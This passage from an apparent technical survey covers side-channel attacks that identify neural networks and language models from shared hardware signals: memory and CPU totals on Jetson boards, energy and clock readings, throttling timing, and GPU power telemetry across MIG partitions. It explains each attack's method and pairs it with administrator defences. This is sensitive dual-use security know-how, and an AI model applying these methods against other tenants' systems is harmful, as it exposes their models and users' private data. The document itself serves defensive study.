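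A harder test used variants absent from the forest's training data. For example, the forest was trained on VGG-11 and VGG-19, then had to classify VGG-13 and VGG-16 as members of the VGG family. Accuracy fell to 87.2% with all three statistics, and the best combination, memory with CPU load, reached 89.8%. The test covered only the five of eight families that had spare variants.

The researchers repeated the work on two faster boards, the Jetson Xavier NX and the Jetson TX2, and trained a new forest for each.

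| Statistics used | NX, known variants | NX, new variants | TX2, known variants | TX2, new variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 98.5% | 79.8% | 98.9% | 95.6% |
| Memory only | 98.6% | 76.8% | 99.7% | 88.8% |
| GPU load only | 94.5% | 79.0% | 97.5% | 60.6% |
| CPU load only | 83.2% | 65.2% | 90.8% | 89.6% |
| Memory and GPU load | 98.9% | 86.6% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| GPU and CPU load | 94.7% | 77.2% | 97.1% | 82.0% |

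Patwari and colleagues conclude that memory is the essential statistic. This is true of the Nano and largely true of the TX2, but on the NX an attacker loses little without it. The bottom row matters most to a defender because it shows a board where the administrator has restricted only the memory total. The attack still identifies the family at least about 95% of the time for known variants and about 80% of the time for new ones.

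The pattern does not depend on PyTorch, the software that ran these networks. When the networks ran in TensorFlow instead, a newly trained forest reached 99.1%, though only four of the families could run on the Nano.

Knowing the victim's network family also makes adversarial images more damaging. In the test on DenseNet, images prepared on the DenseNet family lowered the victim's accuracy by 54.9 percentage points, while images prepared on the victim's exact architecture and two unrelated networks lowered it by only 30 points.

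### Why eight seconds of totals are enough

Three crude statistics can identify the family of a network with millions of weights because the attacker only has to choose among eight families, not reconstruct the network. This choice takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Sampling every 1.6 milliseconds for eight seconds gives 5,000 readings of each value. The Nano has six values (one memory total, one GPU load and one for each of its four CPU cores), which makes 30,000 readings altogether.

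Many readings can make up for poor ones. Suppose that two families differ by an average of *δ* in some stretch of the trace, that random fluctuations have a typical size *σ*, and that the attacker has *n* independent readings. Averaging reduces the fluctuations by a factor of √*n*, so the difference stands out by

*d* = (*δ* ÷ *σ*) × √*n*.

With *n* = 5,000, a difference a twentieth as large as the fluctuations gives *d* = 3.5, which rarely occurs by chance. Memory readings are not independent, since a program that holds 300 megabytes now will probably still hold them 1.6 milliseconds later. If only one reading in 50 adds new information, *n* falls to 100, and the difference must be about a third as large as the fluctuations to give the same *d*. Networks that load weights and run layers in different patterns can easily differ by that much.

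Expanding the list of candidate models from 100 to 1,000 raises the information an attacker needs to pick one from 6.6 bits to only about 10. A longer list makes identification harder mainly because more of its models resemble one another, as DenseNet and ResNet did on the NX.

### Conditions that weaken the attack

The attack relies on there being little background activity, so Patwari and colleagues tested it on the Nano with a second program running. This program repeatedly encrypted and decrypted a block of data, which made memory use rise and fall by roughly the size of the block. They used the same forest as before, trained on recordings made without this program running. Random guessing among the eight families would be right 12.5% of the time.

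| Size of the encrypted block | Known variants | New variants |
|---|---|---|
| No second program | 99% | 87.2% |
| 10 megabytes | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| 50 megabytes | 42.6% | 38.6% |
| 100 megabytes | 16.9% | 21.4% |

The effect depends on the size of the disturbance relative to the victim's own changes in memory use. At 10 megabytes, recognition accuracy fell most for the ResNets and DenseNets. At 50 megabytes, the forest could still recognise AlexNet and VGG, whose weights take up hundreds of megabytes. The encryption also kept the processor busy, so part of the fall probably came from the CPU readings rather than the memory readings.

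It would be unwise to rely on these figures for protection, because the forest had never been trained on noisy recordings and an attacker can train it on them. Wang and colleagues recorded the background activity of 100 popular apps and mixed it into their training data, which raised accuracy on the iPhone from 91.5% to 94.1%. An attacker can also wait until there is less background activity. Patwari and colleagues add that a program as demanding as the 100-megabyte one would slow the victim noticeably, so few owners would want it on such a small board.

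The forest can also only assign a victim to one of its eight families, even if the victim belongs to none of them. This is a limitation of the experiment but perhaps not of the method, because the iPhone study had a way to detect unfamiliar apps. In that study, the attacker knew 100 apps and was also tested on recordings from 500 others. When the classifier spread its confidence over several apps, the attacker treated the app as unknown. The attacker was right 86.0% of the time, in a test where always answering "unknown" would have scored 50%. Nearly all the app names the attacker gave were correct.

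Owners often adapt a standard network by replacing its last layer and retraining it for a new task. When Patwari and colleagues did this for a task with ten categories and much smaller images, the original forest scored 71.7% on the variants it had been trained to identify. AlexNet accounted for much of the drop, because the forest never identified it.

The attacker also needs the same type of board as the victim, because execution times and the number of active cores differ between types. This is a small obstacle, since anyone can buy a Jetson. The phone studies suggest that an exact match may not be necessary. Wang and colleagues trained on data from an iPhone XR and recognised 88.0% of launches on an iPhone 11 with a later version of iOS.

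A more serious limitation is that each recording covered a complete run: the program started, loaded its weights, classified an image and stopped. A network in a real product may load once and then run for weeks. An attacker who starts recording after it has loaded would see only the much flatter trace of repeated classification, unless the program restarts. The published accuracy therefore probably applies best to devices that load networks on demand.

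### Language models

Two years after the Jetson study, *LLM-FIN* (2024) applied the same approach to language models on small devices. It used only memory statistics, on the grounds that an ordinary user can read little else on a well-secured device. A classifier trained on labelled recordings assigned known models to the right family more than 95% of the time, and it also recognised models that were not in its training data.

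The result is important because it answers a natural objection to the earlier work, that image classifiers from the 2010s are unusually easy to tell apart. It still only concerns identifying a model's family from a list, and neither study attempted to recover prompts or answers from the total.

A memory total might in principle reveal something about the length of the text a language model is handling. As the model writes, it keeps intermediate results for every token so far in the key-value cache, which grows with each new token. However, serving software often reserves memory for this cache in advance, so the total stays level as the cache fills. An owner can do this deliberately by reserving one fixed block of memory at the start and working within it. This would flatten the memory trace but leave processor load unchanged, and on the Jetson boards GPU load alone was enough to identify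 more than 94% of known variants.

### Closing the files as well as the tool

Besides adding noise, Patwari and colleagues suggested removing tegrastats, letting only administrators run it, or running a watchdog that terminates suspicious uses of it. They did not test any of these measures, and all of them could fail because tegrastats only displays figures that the attacker may be able to get elsewhere.

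The kernel publishes the CPU figures in `/proc/stat` and the memory total in `/proc/meminfo`. On a standard Linux system every user can read both files, so removing tegrastats or restricting it to root leaves the most useful statistics open to any program that reads the files directly. On Jetson boards the administrator should also check `/sys`, where NVIDIA's driver publishes the GPU's load.

A watchdog has to recognise an attacker by its behaviour, such as reading the same file hundreds of times a second. An attacker can slow down, which makes it harder to distinguish from monitoring software that also reads files repeatedly but less often. Apple reviews every app before sale, yet the monitoring apps from both iOS studies passed. Wang and colleagues also found all three of the interfaces they needed in 4,243 of 5,857 ordinary apps, so the presence of these interfaces is weak evidence of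 an app's purpose.

The restriction therefore has to apply to the system-wide totals themselves. Linux's `hidepid` option hides other users' processes in `/proc` but does not affect the totals. Similarly, a container normally has its own view of `/proc` that lists only its own processes, but the files with the totals still come from the kernel that all the containers share, so they describe the whole machine.

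| Reading | Where Linux provides it | With `hidepid` | In an ordinary container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory used by another tenant's program | That program's directory in `/proc` | Hidden | Hidden |
| Memory in use on the whole machine | `/proc/meminfo` | Visible | Visible |
| Load on each CPU core | `/proc/stat` | Visible | Visible |
| Total and free memory | The `sysinfo` system call | Visible | Visible |

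A provider that rents out containers can thus unknowingly repeat what happened on iOS. Its customers cannot list one another's programs, so they appear fully isolated, but each can still monitor everyone's total memory use.

Administrators have several ways to close the totals:

- They can change the permissions on the files so that only root can read them, or write a security policy that denies the files to particular programs.
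- Since version 5.8, Linux can mount `/proc` with the option `subset=pid`, which leaves out everything except the directories for individual programs. The Jetson Nano in the 2022 study ran an older kernel without this option.
- In containers, they can install LXCFS, which replaces the main files with versions calculated from the container's own limits and use.

None of these measures affects `sysinfo`, a direct request to the kernel that involves no file. Some container managers can intercept the request and return the container's own figures, but only if the administrator enables this. Blocking access to the files stops standard tools such as `free` and `top` from working, and a program that sizes itself by the available memory may end up with a poor setting or fail to start. LXCFS avoids most of these problems because it gives each container its own figures, which are more useful than the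 machine's totals to a program that may use only a small part of the machine.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so its `/proc` describes only that virtual machine. This hides the host's memory total without breaking any tools. However, `/proc/stat` can still reveal a little about neighbouring workloads through "steal time", the time during which a virtual processor was ready to run but the physical processor was busy with something else. Steal time is much coarser than a memory trace.

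A simple test works for all of these arrangements. Under one account, the administrator runs a program that reserves and releases a known amount of memory at regular intervals, say 500 megabytes every two seconds. A second program, run from an ordinary account and from inside each kind of container that tenants receive, records every total it can read, including those returned by `sysinfo`. If any recorded total rises and falls in the same pattern, the restriction has failed. The administrator then repeats the test with a program that alternates between heavy and light CPU work, and again with one that does the same on the GPU.

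### What an attacker can still time on shared memory

Even if an administrator restricts access to all system-wide statistics on a Jetson board, the CPU and GPU still compete for the same memory, and a program can time the contention. Cieslewicz (2022) did this on a Jetson AGX Xavier in *Extracting Neural Network Models via Contention-Based Side Channel Attacks*. The attacker's program ran on the CPU with ordinary privileges and copied data continually, at about 52 gigabytes a second when nothing interfered. When a network ran on the GPU, the copying slowed depending on how much memory traffic the current layer needed.

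The resulting trace resembles a sound recording in which each layer is a letter, so Cieslewicz transcribed it with methods from speech recognition, getting 5% of the layers wrong on average. The transcript is more detailed than anything Patwari and colleagues obtained, because it gives the sequence of layers and not just the family. Unlike reading a total, copying data at full speed occupies the processor and slows everything else that uses the memory, so this method is also easier to notice.

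Two attacks from 2026 show that newer shared-memory machines have similar problems. *SLAC* (2026) concerns Apple's own chips, in which the CPU and GPU share a large cache as well as the memory. An ordinary CPU program with no access to the GPU fills parts of this cache with its own data and later times how long the data takes to read back. Slow reads show where the GPU's work has pushed the data out. From this pattern, the attack infers a language model's inputs and outputs, which are far more sensitive than the model's family. On NVIDIA's GH200, where CPU and GPU memory are closely linked, Nazaraliyev and colleagues could even learn about a tenant's CPU work while that tenant ran nothing on the GPU.

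Restricting access to system-wide totals is still worthwhile on these machines, because it prevents the one attack that needs no skill and has no detectable effect on the victim's performance. But if the workload is valuable enough that somebody would time the memory or the cache to learn about it, its owner has to keep untrusted programs off the machine.

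## Restricting power, temperature and clock readings

The kernel can report each tenant's memory use separately because it records which program reserved what. No such record exists for electricity, since one sensor measures the current flowing into a whole processor or graphics card without showing which program used it. Heat is even harder to divide among programs because it spreads across the chip and lingers after a program stops. A device also adjusts its clock speed to its total power use and temperature, so clock readings depend on every tenant's work too.

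An administrator therefore cannot easily do for power what LXCFS does for memory, and has to choose between showing tenants the total and hiding it. Hiding just one of the three readings achieves little, because they depend on one another. If a chip draws a steady *P* watts for long enough, its temperature settles at about

*T* = *A* + *R* × *P*,

where *A* is the temperature of the surrounding air and *R* is the rise in degrees for each watt, which depends on the cooling. If *R* is 0.15, a model that draws 40 watts more than another makes the chip 6 degrees hotter. Temperature changes too slowly to show brief fluctuations, but it still reveals the average power.

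### Encryption keys from a processor's energy readings

Intel's processors measure the energy they use as part of RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), a mechanism that limits their power use. From 2013, Linux published this measurement in files that every user could read. *PLATYPUS*, by Lipp, Kogler and colleagues, showed in November 2020 that an unprivileged program could use these files to recover encryption keys from other software on the same processor.

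The power a chip uses while computing is roughly

*P* = *α* × *C* × *V*² × *F*,

plus some losses. *F* is the clock frequency, *V* the voltage, *C* the electrical capacitance of the circuits and *α* the probability that a circuit switches between 0 and 1. The last of these depends on the data. For example, the energy used by a multiplication varied measurably with the number of 1s in the number being multiplied.

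A single reading is too crude to reveal a key, so the attack combines many. For each possible value of a small part of the key, the attacker predicts how the energy should vary from one encryption to the next, then keeps the value whose predictions best match the readings. Lipp and colleagues recovered keys from the Linux kernel and from SGX in 26 hours on a quiet machine and in 277 hours under realistic conditions.

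Background activity slowed the attacks but did not stop them. In another experiment, the researchers used the energy readings to find where the kernel sits in memory, which Linux randomises to hinder attackers. With the processor half loaded, the success rate fell to 22%, and ten times as many measurements raised it to 46%. More measurements help because the other programs' activity is unrelated to the secret and averages out.

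On 10 November 2020, the day the researchers published, the Linux developers released a version that lets only root read the energy files. They kept the files because some system programs need them, such as thermald, which manages power and heat, according to *ChangeLog 5.9.8* (2020). Intel (2022) saw no explicit need for unprivileged programs to have the readings. On a system without the fix, the administrator can set the permissions of every `energy_uj` file under `/sys/class/powercap` to 400, so that only the owner, root, can read it. Linux recreates these files at each start, so a start-up script has to repeat the change.

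The new permissions don't block the root user inside a container in Docker's usual arrangement, because that user also counts as root under the host's file permissions. Docker has hidden the energy files from containers by default since version 24.0.7, released in 2023. For virtual machines, Intel suggests that the hypervisor deny untrusted guests access to the underlying registers.

The restriction covers only one interface. Apple's M1 and M2 chips later proved to have a similar weakness, because macOS let ordinary programs read power figures that varied with the data the processor was handling. Several related readings remain open on Linux.

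| Reading | Where programs get it | Ordinary users, by default |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used by an Intel processor | `/sys/class/powercap` | Blocked since November 2020 |
| Clock speed of the processor cores | `/sys/devices/system/cpu` | Allowed |
| Temperatures | `/sys/class/thermal`, `/sys/class/hwmon` | Allowed |
| Power, temperature and clock speed of an NVIDIA GPU | NVML | Allowed |

### Clock speed as a substitute for power

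A part of the Linux kernel called a governor saves energy by lowering the processor's clock speed when there is little to do, and raises it when the processor is busy. Any user can read this speed. In *Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services*, Malan, Peluso and colleagues (2023) used it to identify neural networks on two small ARM processors.

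The researchers first sent the victim's network one request after another. This failed because it kept the processor so busy that the governor held the clock at its maximum speed whichever network was running. They then added pauses between requests. A small network finishes sooner and leaves the processor idle longer, so the governor sets a lower clock speed than for a large one. They ran four 10-second tests, with pauses of 5, 20, 50 and 100 milliseconds, and read the clock speed every 10 milliseconds. A classifier trained on an identical device identified which of 12 networks was running with 98.7% accuracy on a Raspberry Pi 4 and 92.4% on a Jetson TX2.

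An administrator can block clock-speed readings from the `scaling_cur_freq` files by letting only root open them, but on Intel and AMD machines `/proc/cpuinfo` also gives the clock speed. The administrator can also choose a governor that keeps the speed constant, though this uses more electricity.

With either measure in place, this attacker could still gather evidence by timing the responses to its own requests. On the Raspberry Pi, the average response time ranged from 4.7 milliseconds for the smallest network to 119.6 milliseconds for the largest. Some networks had similar response times (21.6 and 23.4 milliseconds, for example), so the clock readings probably helped to tell them apart. Hiding the clock readings is more useful against a neighbour who can't send requests to the model.

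### Throttling turns power into time

An attacker who cannot read power or clock speed may still be able to infer the victim's power use. When a processor reaches a limit on power, current or temperature, it slows its clock, which is called throttling. Every program on the affected cores, including the attacker's, then takes longer to run, and the delay depends on how much power the victim is using.

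A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose the attacker's program uses *a* watts for each gigahertz of clock speed and the victim's uses *v*. If the voltage stays constant, the total is (*a* + *v*) × *F*. At a power limit of *L* watts, the processor has to run at *F* = *L* ÷ (*a* + *v*), so a loop of *N* clock cycles takes

*T* = *N* ÷ *F* = *N* × (*a* + *v*) ÷ *L*.

Suppose the limit is 100 watts, *a* = 20 and the loop takes 10 million cycles. Beside a victim with *v* = 10, the clock runs at 3.33 gigahertz and the loop takes 3.0 milliseconds. With *v* = 15, the clock runs at 2.86 gigahertz and the loop takes 3.5 milliseconds. The attacker knows *a*, *N* and the loop's duration, so they can again calculate a total from the clock speed and subtract the part they know. If the processor stays below its limits, the clock runs at its normal speed and the loop takes the same time beside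 either victim.

In *Hertzbleed* (2022), Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues turned power attacks on Intel and AMD processors into timing attacks that need no power reading. *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (2022) found that throttling still leaks information when Intel's response to *PLATYPUS* is active. That response included adding noise to the energy readings in some configurations, but Intel explains that the processor's own power control still uses the exact measurement, so the noise doesn't affect when the processor throttles or by how much.

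Intel stated that all its processors are affected, and AMD stated that several of its processors are, according to the project's website, *Hertzbleed Attack*. Turning off Turbo Boost, which lets Intel processors run above their standard speed, is not a complete solution. Intel says in BleepingComputer's *New Hertzbleed side channel attack affects Intel AMD CPUs* (2022) that throttling occurs at these limits whether or not Turbo Boost is on.

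### Model families from throttling alone

The 2022 attacks were mainly a concern for cryptography. In *Architectural Whispers*, Nazari, Fang and colleagues (2024) used throttling to attack neural networks. Their attacker ran six small programs made of arithmetic that draws a lot of power, and timed each one 20,000 times while the victim's model processed inputs on the same processor, though not necessarily on the same core. A clock accurate to about 100 microseconds was enough, so making timers somewhat less precise would not help much.

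The attacker first had to push the processor to its power limit. With administrator rights, the attacker simply lowered the limit. An ordinary user instead had to run a demanding program on at least two thirds of the idle cores. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 models from eight families, including ResNet, VGG and BERT (an early transformer for text), then tested it on new recordings of those models and on 11 models that it had not seen. An ordinary user got these results:

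| Processor | Family, known models | Family, new models | Exact model, known models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon W-2135 | 93% | 86% | 90% |
| Intel Xeon E5-2650 v2 | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| AMD EPYC 7302, with an NVIDIA RTX 3070 | 83% | 81% | 77% |

The study's main result, 96% accuracy, is for an attacker with administrator rights. An ordinary user averaged 89% on known models, which is still high for eight families. This test was harder than the Jetson experiments in one respect, because the model had already loaded before the attacker began measuring. An attacker could therefore use throttling against a service that has been running for weeks, provided it is busy.

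The victim ran only one model at a time, in batches of 1,000 inputs, and the attacker had trained on the same type of processor. On a busy server, other tenants would also change the total power. Their work might also bring the processor to its limit, so the attacker would not need to.

Nazari and colleagues point out that file permissions cannot prevent this attack, because any program can time its own work. The most direct defence is to cap the clock at a speed low enough that the processor stays below its limits even under full load, but the provider then gives up the extra speed the processor could reach under light load. Fixing the clock at its maximum does not help, and the researchers' own machines used that setting. Limiting each tenant to a small share of the cores makes it harder for one tenant to force the processor to throttle, but several tenants could still do so together.

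Power management can leak information through timing in another way. Each core in recent Intel server processors has a unit for multiplying matrices, AMX, and the processor switches off parts of it when it is idle. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *GATEBLEED* that the next matrix instruction can then take up to 20,000 clock cycles longer. An attacker on the same core can time a matrix instruction, and if it runs fast, someone has used the unit recently.

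That one fact can be revealing when a model's workload depends on its input. The researchers identified the expert chosen by a mixture-of-experts model with 100% accuracy. They also inferred with 81% accuracy whether an example had been in a transformer's training data. The transformer could stop early when it was confident, and models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on.

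Lenovo released firmware in June 2024 that mitigates the most serious variants. Kalyanapu and colleagues also propose turning the unit off whenever the core switches programs, which increased power use by 2% to 12%. If a provider never let two tenants use the same core, they would not share the unit that the local attack relies on.

### Identifying transformers from GPU power and temperature

On GPUs, any user can normally read power draw through NVML, so an attacker does not need to infer it from timing. *Energon* used NVML to identify transformers, with an unprivileged program that recorded a GPU's power and temperature about 7 times a second for 120 seconds.

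The first tests used a laptop GPU, the GTX 1660 Ti. Power rose to about 6 watts while a small translation model processed a sentence, then climbed in steps to about 20 watts as the model produced the translation. The steps occurred because each new word gave the model more text to process. Models with more layers used more power and produced more steps.

The main tests used an A40 data-centre GPU and eight pretrained language models, which ran continuously during each recording. The researchers sorted the models into four families, partly by the laboratory that released them, and made 100 recordings of each model. They trained and tested the classifier five times, holding back a different fifth of the recordings each time. The best result was 95.00% and the average was 89%. For eight vision models in four other families, the best was 91.25% and the average was 84.75%.

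The averages are the better guide to what an attacker could expect, but they look more impressive than they are. Four of the eight language models belonged to one family, T5, so always guessing "T5" would have scored 50%. The largest family of vision models had three members, so always guessing that family would have scored 37.5%. All the models in the test recordings were also in the training recordings. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the attack would classify a new member of a known family, a case Patwari and colleagues did test on the Jetson.

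Given the model's family, however, the classifier could identify details of the design very reliably. It told the four T5 models apart without error, and also the two from Meta. This is plausible because models of different sizes put different loads on the GPU for minutes at a time, long enough for a slow sensor to measure the difference.

Running other programs on the GPU did little to reduce the attack's accuracy. With a large matrix multiplication running beside the victim, average accuracy for language-model families was 89.25%, practically the same as without it. Accuracy fell only slightly with three or four processes. In a comparison of different kinds of background work, a large matrix multiplication lowered accuracy by 4%. These background programs were probably too steady to hide much.

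Temperature is less dependable than these results suggest, because the researchers let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording. A shared GPU would still be warm from whatever ran before. The researchers argue that an attacker would not need to wait for the GPU to cool if the service runs the same model continuously, which seems right once the temperature has settled.

### Argued on the A40, measured on the A100

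*Energon* assumes that a provider has divided a GPU with MIG and that the victim and attacker are in separate virtual machines. It argues that MIG divides compute units and memory but not the physical sensors, so an attacker in one partition can see how much power another uses. The paper also describes its tests with several processes in these terms.

However, the GTX 1660 Ti predates MIG, and the A40 does not support it. The experiments therefore show that one program can identify another from the power and temperature of a GPU they share, but they do not measure leakage between MIG partitions. The researchers infer that leakage from how the sensors work. Their claim about virtual machines is also open to some doubt, because nvidia-smi usually shows power and temperature as not available in a guest that uses an NVIDIA virtual GPU.

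Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, measured an A100 divided with MIG. A process without root rights, in a container that had only one small partition, could read the power draw of the whole device. *PolicySniff* (2026) had found the same on an A100. Containers therefore do not block access to this reading, at least with the drivers that the two studies used.

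The study mainly investigated whether power readings could reveal something about a person whose earlier conversation a known model had stored, a more ambitious aim than identifying a model. Some newer models replace part of the key-value cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates with each token. This state can retain information from a private conversation after the user has moved on to harmless topics.

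The model in the GPU experiments, Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, is a mixture-of-experts model, and its recurrent state influences which experts it selects. The researchers put 16 conversations into one batch. Fifteen were copies of a reference conversation known to the attacker, and one was the victim's. All 16 then received the same 8 public tokens. The copies always chose the same 6 experts at each of the model's 40 layers, so a batch of copies alone required 40 × 8 × 6 = 1,920 pieces of expert work. Adding the victim's conversation raised this to

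1,920 + *Z*,

where *Z* counts the experts that the victim's conversation selected and the copies did not. In a preliminary test with 32 victims, *Z* ranged from 209 to 465.

A larger *Z* keeps the GPU busy for longer. The attacker recorded the power every 20 milliseconds to find when it dropped back to the idle level. After many repetitions of the batch, the victim's conversation delayed the drop by about 1.1 seconds on average. A crude total could reveal such a small difference because the attacker needed only the time of the drop, not the exact wattage. By repeating the measurement with four reference conversations, the attacker could estimate how similar the victim's conversation was to each.

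The secret in this case was the writer's age. The texts came from SynthPAI, a collection of comments by 300 invented authors with labelled ages. The researchers trained their predictor on some authors and tested it on 60 others. As a baseline, they guessed the training authors' median age for every test author.

| What the victim's session contained | Average error from power readings | Average error from exact similarities | Baseline error |
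|---|---|---|---|
| Only the recurrent state came from the author's text | 7.78 years | 7.56 years | 11.33 years |
| Everything that the model normally stores | 9.64 years | 8.32 years | 11.33 years |

In the first experiment, the power readings reduced the error by 3.56 years, with a 95% interval from 2.04 to 5.03. The exact similarities were only slightly better, so the sensor lost very little information. The second experiment, which is closer to a real service, showed a modest improvement of 1.69 years. It used the same 60 authors, so it is not an independent confirmation. With an average error of almost ten years, the attacker also learns little about any one person.

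The researchers tightly controlled the conditions. They reserved memory in the victim's partition so that no other job would start there, and in the first experiment they removed the neighbouring partition. Measuring one author took 320 seconds. In the second experiment, the service also allowed the attacker to add public text to the victim's stored conversation and have the model process it together with the reference conversations. A commercial service would have little reason to let one customer do this to another.

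The attacker in the age experiments used an ordinary account on the host machine, not a tenant's account in a neighbouring partition. Fu and colleagues measured leakage from a partition into a reading for the whole device, and showed separately that a container in a partition can obtain that reading. They did not carry out the complete attack from one partition against another. The container would get the same reading as the host account, so the main obstacle would probably be other tenants' work, which could hide the drop in power. They advise operators to treat power readings for a whole GPU as tenants' data, which is sensible even if inferring someone's age this way remains a laboratory exercise, because identifying a busy model takes much less precision.

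### Disabling telemetry on NVIDIA GPUs

In response to the findings reported to it in *Energon*, NVIDIA said that telemetry should be disabled for sensitive uses such as MIG and confidential computing. It added that it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. The reply, as *Energon* summarises it, does not explain how to disable telemetry.

A single setting restricts access to performance counters, but there seems to be no equivalent for power, temperature and clock readings. By default, anyone who can open the driver's device files can read all three through NVML, even when counters are restricted. NVML's permission for clock speeds controls only who may change them. An administrator therefore has to block access to NVML, and the best way to do so depends on how tenants use the machine.

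An administrator can easily block accounts that don't need the GPU by restricting access to the driver's device files. The driver normally lets every user open these files, such as `/dev/nvidiactl`, but the options `NVreg_DeviceFileMode`, `NVreg_DeviceFileUID` and `NVreg_DeviceFileGID` can limit them to one group. An account outside the group then cannot run work on the GPU or read its telemetry. This would stop a host account like the one in the age experiments, which never ran anything on the GPU. It cannot stop a tenant who has a partition, because the tenant's programs need the same device files to compute.

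In containers, NVIDIA's toolkit controls which parts of the driver a tenant receives. The `utility` part contains nvidia-smi and the NVML library, and containers usually get it along with `compute`, the part that runs programs. The operator can leave out `utility`, which stops standard tools from working. But a tenant may be able to bring a copy of NVML and use it with the remaining device files, so this measure resembles removing tegrastats from a Jetson. Some legitimate software also needs NVML, including NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs.

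Virtual machines offer a firmer boundary, because the provider's software sits between the guest and the sensor. If the guest's nvidia-smi shows no power or temperature readings, the tenant probably cannot read them directly. On the host, the provider can still monitor the readings it needs to prevent overheating and plan capacity.

*Energon* proposes that manufacturers let only administrators read the sensors, while ordinary users can still see the figures for GPU use and memory. This would help only if those figures covered just the user's own partition, because an attacker can use device-wide totals to identify a network's family, as was shown on the Jetson boards.

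A provider could give tenants an estimate of their power use, calculated from the activity in each partition. Some older Intel processors estimated their energy use instead of measuring it. Lipp and colleagues tested one and could distinguish types of instruction but not the data being processed. An estimate based only on a tenant's own activity would contain no information about its neighbours, although it would be less accurate than a sensor reading.

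To check the result, the administrator can adapt the test used for memory totals. The first program alternately keeps the GPU busy for a minute and leaves it idle for a minute, because temperature responds slowly. The second program looks for that cycle in every power, temperature, clock and fan reading, and should query NVML directly as well as through nvidia-smi. The administrator also needs to run the test on tenants' virtual machines.

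The second program should also time a fixed piece of work in its own partition. All the partitions on a GPU share the board's power limit, so a demanding neighbour might slow them all by making the GPU throttle, as on a processor. Neither *Energon* nor the study of recurrent state tested for this. If the timings follow the cycle too, hiding the telemetry is not enough, and the provider has to either lower the clock until the GPU stays within its power limit or stop placing untrusted tenants on the same board.

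## Dividing one GPU into hardware partitions

MIG, which NVIDIA recommends for sensitive workloads, gives each partition of a GPU its own copy of most of the components that earlier attacks relied on. But the partitions still share a few others, and since 2023 researchers have used several of these to identify models running in another partition.

An administrator can block readings that the driver reports for a shared component, such as power and temperature. Preventing tenants from timing the component usually requires new hardware or a new driver.

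### What MIG and MPS divide

An NVIDIA GPU does its arithmetic in blocks called streaming multiprocessors. The H100 has 132 of them, each with its own small cache. A switch called the crossbar connects them all to a larger second-level cache and, beyond it, the GPU's memory.

MIG divides this whole path. According to Gu and colleagues' summary of NVIDIA's documents, each partition (NVIDIA calls it an instance) gets its own multiprocessors, crossbar ports, slices of the second-level cache, memory controllers and memory channels. A GPU can have up to four or seven partitions, depending on the model. NVIDIA introduced MIG with the A100 in 2020 and a second version with the H100 in 2022. NVIDIA promises that workloads in different partitions do not interfere with one another in the second-level cache, and claims that the second version also mitigates side-channel attacks on that cache.

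MPS, the service that runs several tenants' kernels side by side, provides much weaker isolation. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Veiled Pathways* that it can limit each program to a share of the multiprocessors and memory, but the share is only a quota. A program may run on different multiprocessors from one moment to the next, and all the programs compete for the same caches and memory bandwidth.

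| Component | Under MPS | Under MIG |
|---|---|---|
| Multiprocessors | A quota for each program | Separate |
| GPU memory | A quota for each program | Separate |
| Second-level cache and memory bandwidth | Shared | Separate |
| Engines for copying data and for video and images | Shared | Separate |
| Last-level cache of address translations | Shared | Shared on the A100 |
| Link to the CPU and main memory | Shared | Shared |

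An administrator turns on MIG for the GPU and chooses from a fixed list of partition sizes. On an 80-gigabyte A100, for example, the `1g.10gb` size has one of the seven compute shares and 10 gigabytes of memory. The administrator can split a partition's multiprocessors into several "compute instances", but these still share the partition's memory and cache. Tenants who don't trust each other therefore each need a full partition, which NVIDIA calls a GPU instance. Partitions disappear when the machine restarts, so a start-up script has to recreate them before any tenant's work begins.

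### Contention attacks that partitioning stops

In Prime+Probe, the classic cache attack, the attacker fills part of a cache and later checks which of its data the victim has pushed out. Researchers have used it on GPUs without Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) partitioning, but it only works if the attacker and victim fill the same cache.

Gu and colleagues tested whether activity in one MIG partition can displace another partition's data from the second-level cache. One program filled its own partition's cache while a program in another partition read and wrote memory, launched kernels and performed other common tasks. Over 1,000 repetitions, the only activity that displaced the first program's data was closing a GPU program, which emptied the second-level cache in every partition. An attacker might learn from this that a program has ended, but programs close too rarely for the effect to reveal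 much else.

The 2018 attack on a neural network also fails under MIG, because the attacker can't run anything on the victim's multiprocessors or compete for its cache. *PolicySniff* found that Kim and colleagues' time-slicing probe fails across partitions too.

Gu and colleagues conclude that MIG defeats nearly all the older attacks between programs sharing a GPU, including those on the arithmetic units and the scheduler. This is good evidence for choosing MIG over MPS, but those attacks were designed for components that MIG divides. Later researchers have looked for components that MIG leaves shared.

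### Traffic between the GPU and the CPU

Most GPUs exchange data with the CPU and main memory over a link called PCI Express (PCIe). MIG gives each partition its own engine for copying data but does not divide the link. Miao and colleagues split an A100 into seven partitions and timed a copy from main memory to one of them while others made the same copy. If *k* partitions share a link of bandwidth *B* equally, copying *S* bytes takes

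*T* = *k* × *S* ÷ *B*,

and the measured times did rise roughly in proportion to *k*.

NVML reports PCIe traffic over the previous 20 milliseconds, and an ordinary user could read this figure from another partition. For an attacker, this is easier than timing its own copies to estimate how much the neighbours are sending. The researchers used the figure to identify 12 language models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5. They recorded each model 60 times and reached 93.75% accuracy, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

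The victim in this experiment kept its weights in main memory and sent them to the GPU as needed, a technique called offloading that people use when a model is too large for the GPU's memory. The 12 models were small enough to fit in a partition, so offloading created traffic that their owners would normally avoid. Gu and colleagues note that a model held entirely in GPU memory causes very little PCIe traffic while it answers requests.

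An owner can therefore get considerable protection by renting a partition large enough for the whole model. A provider that sells only small partitions may push customers into offloading, and so expose them to this attack. Even without offloading, the link carries the weights when the model first loads.

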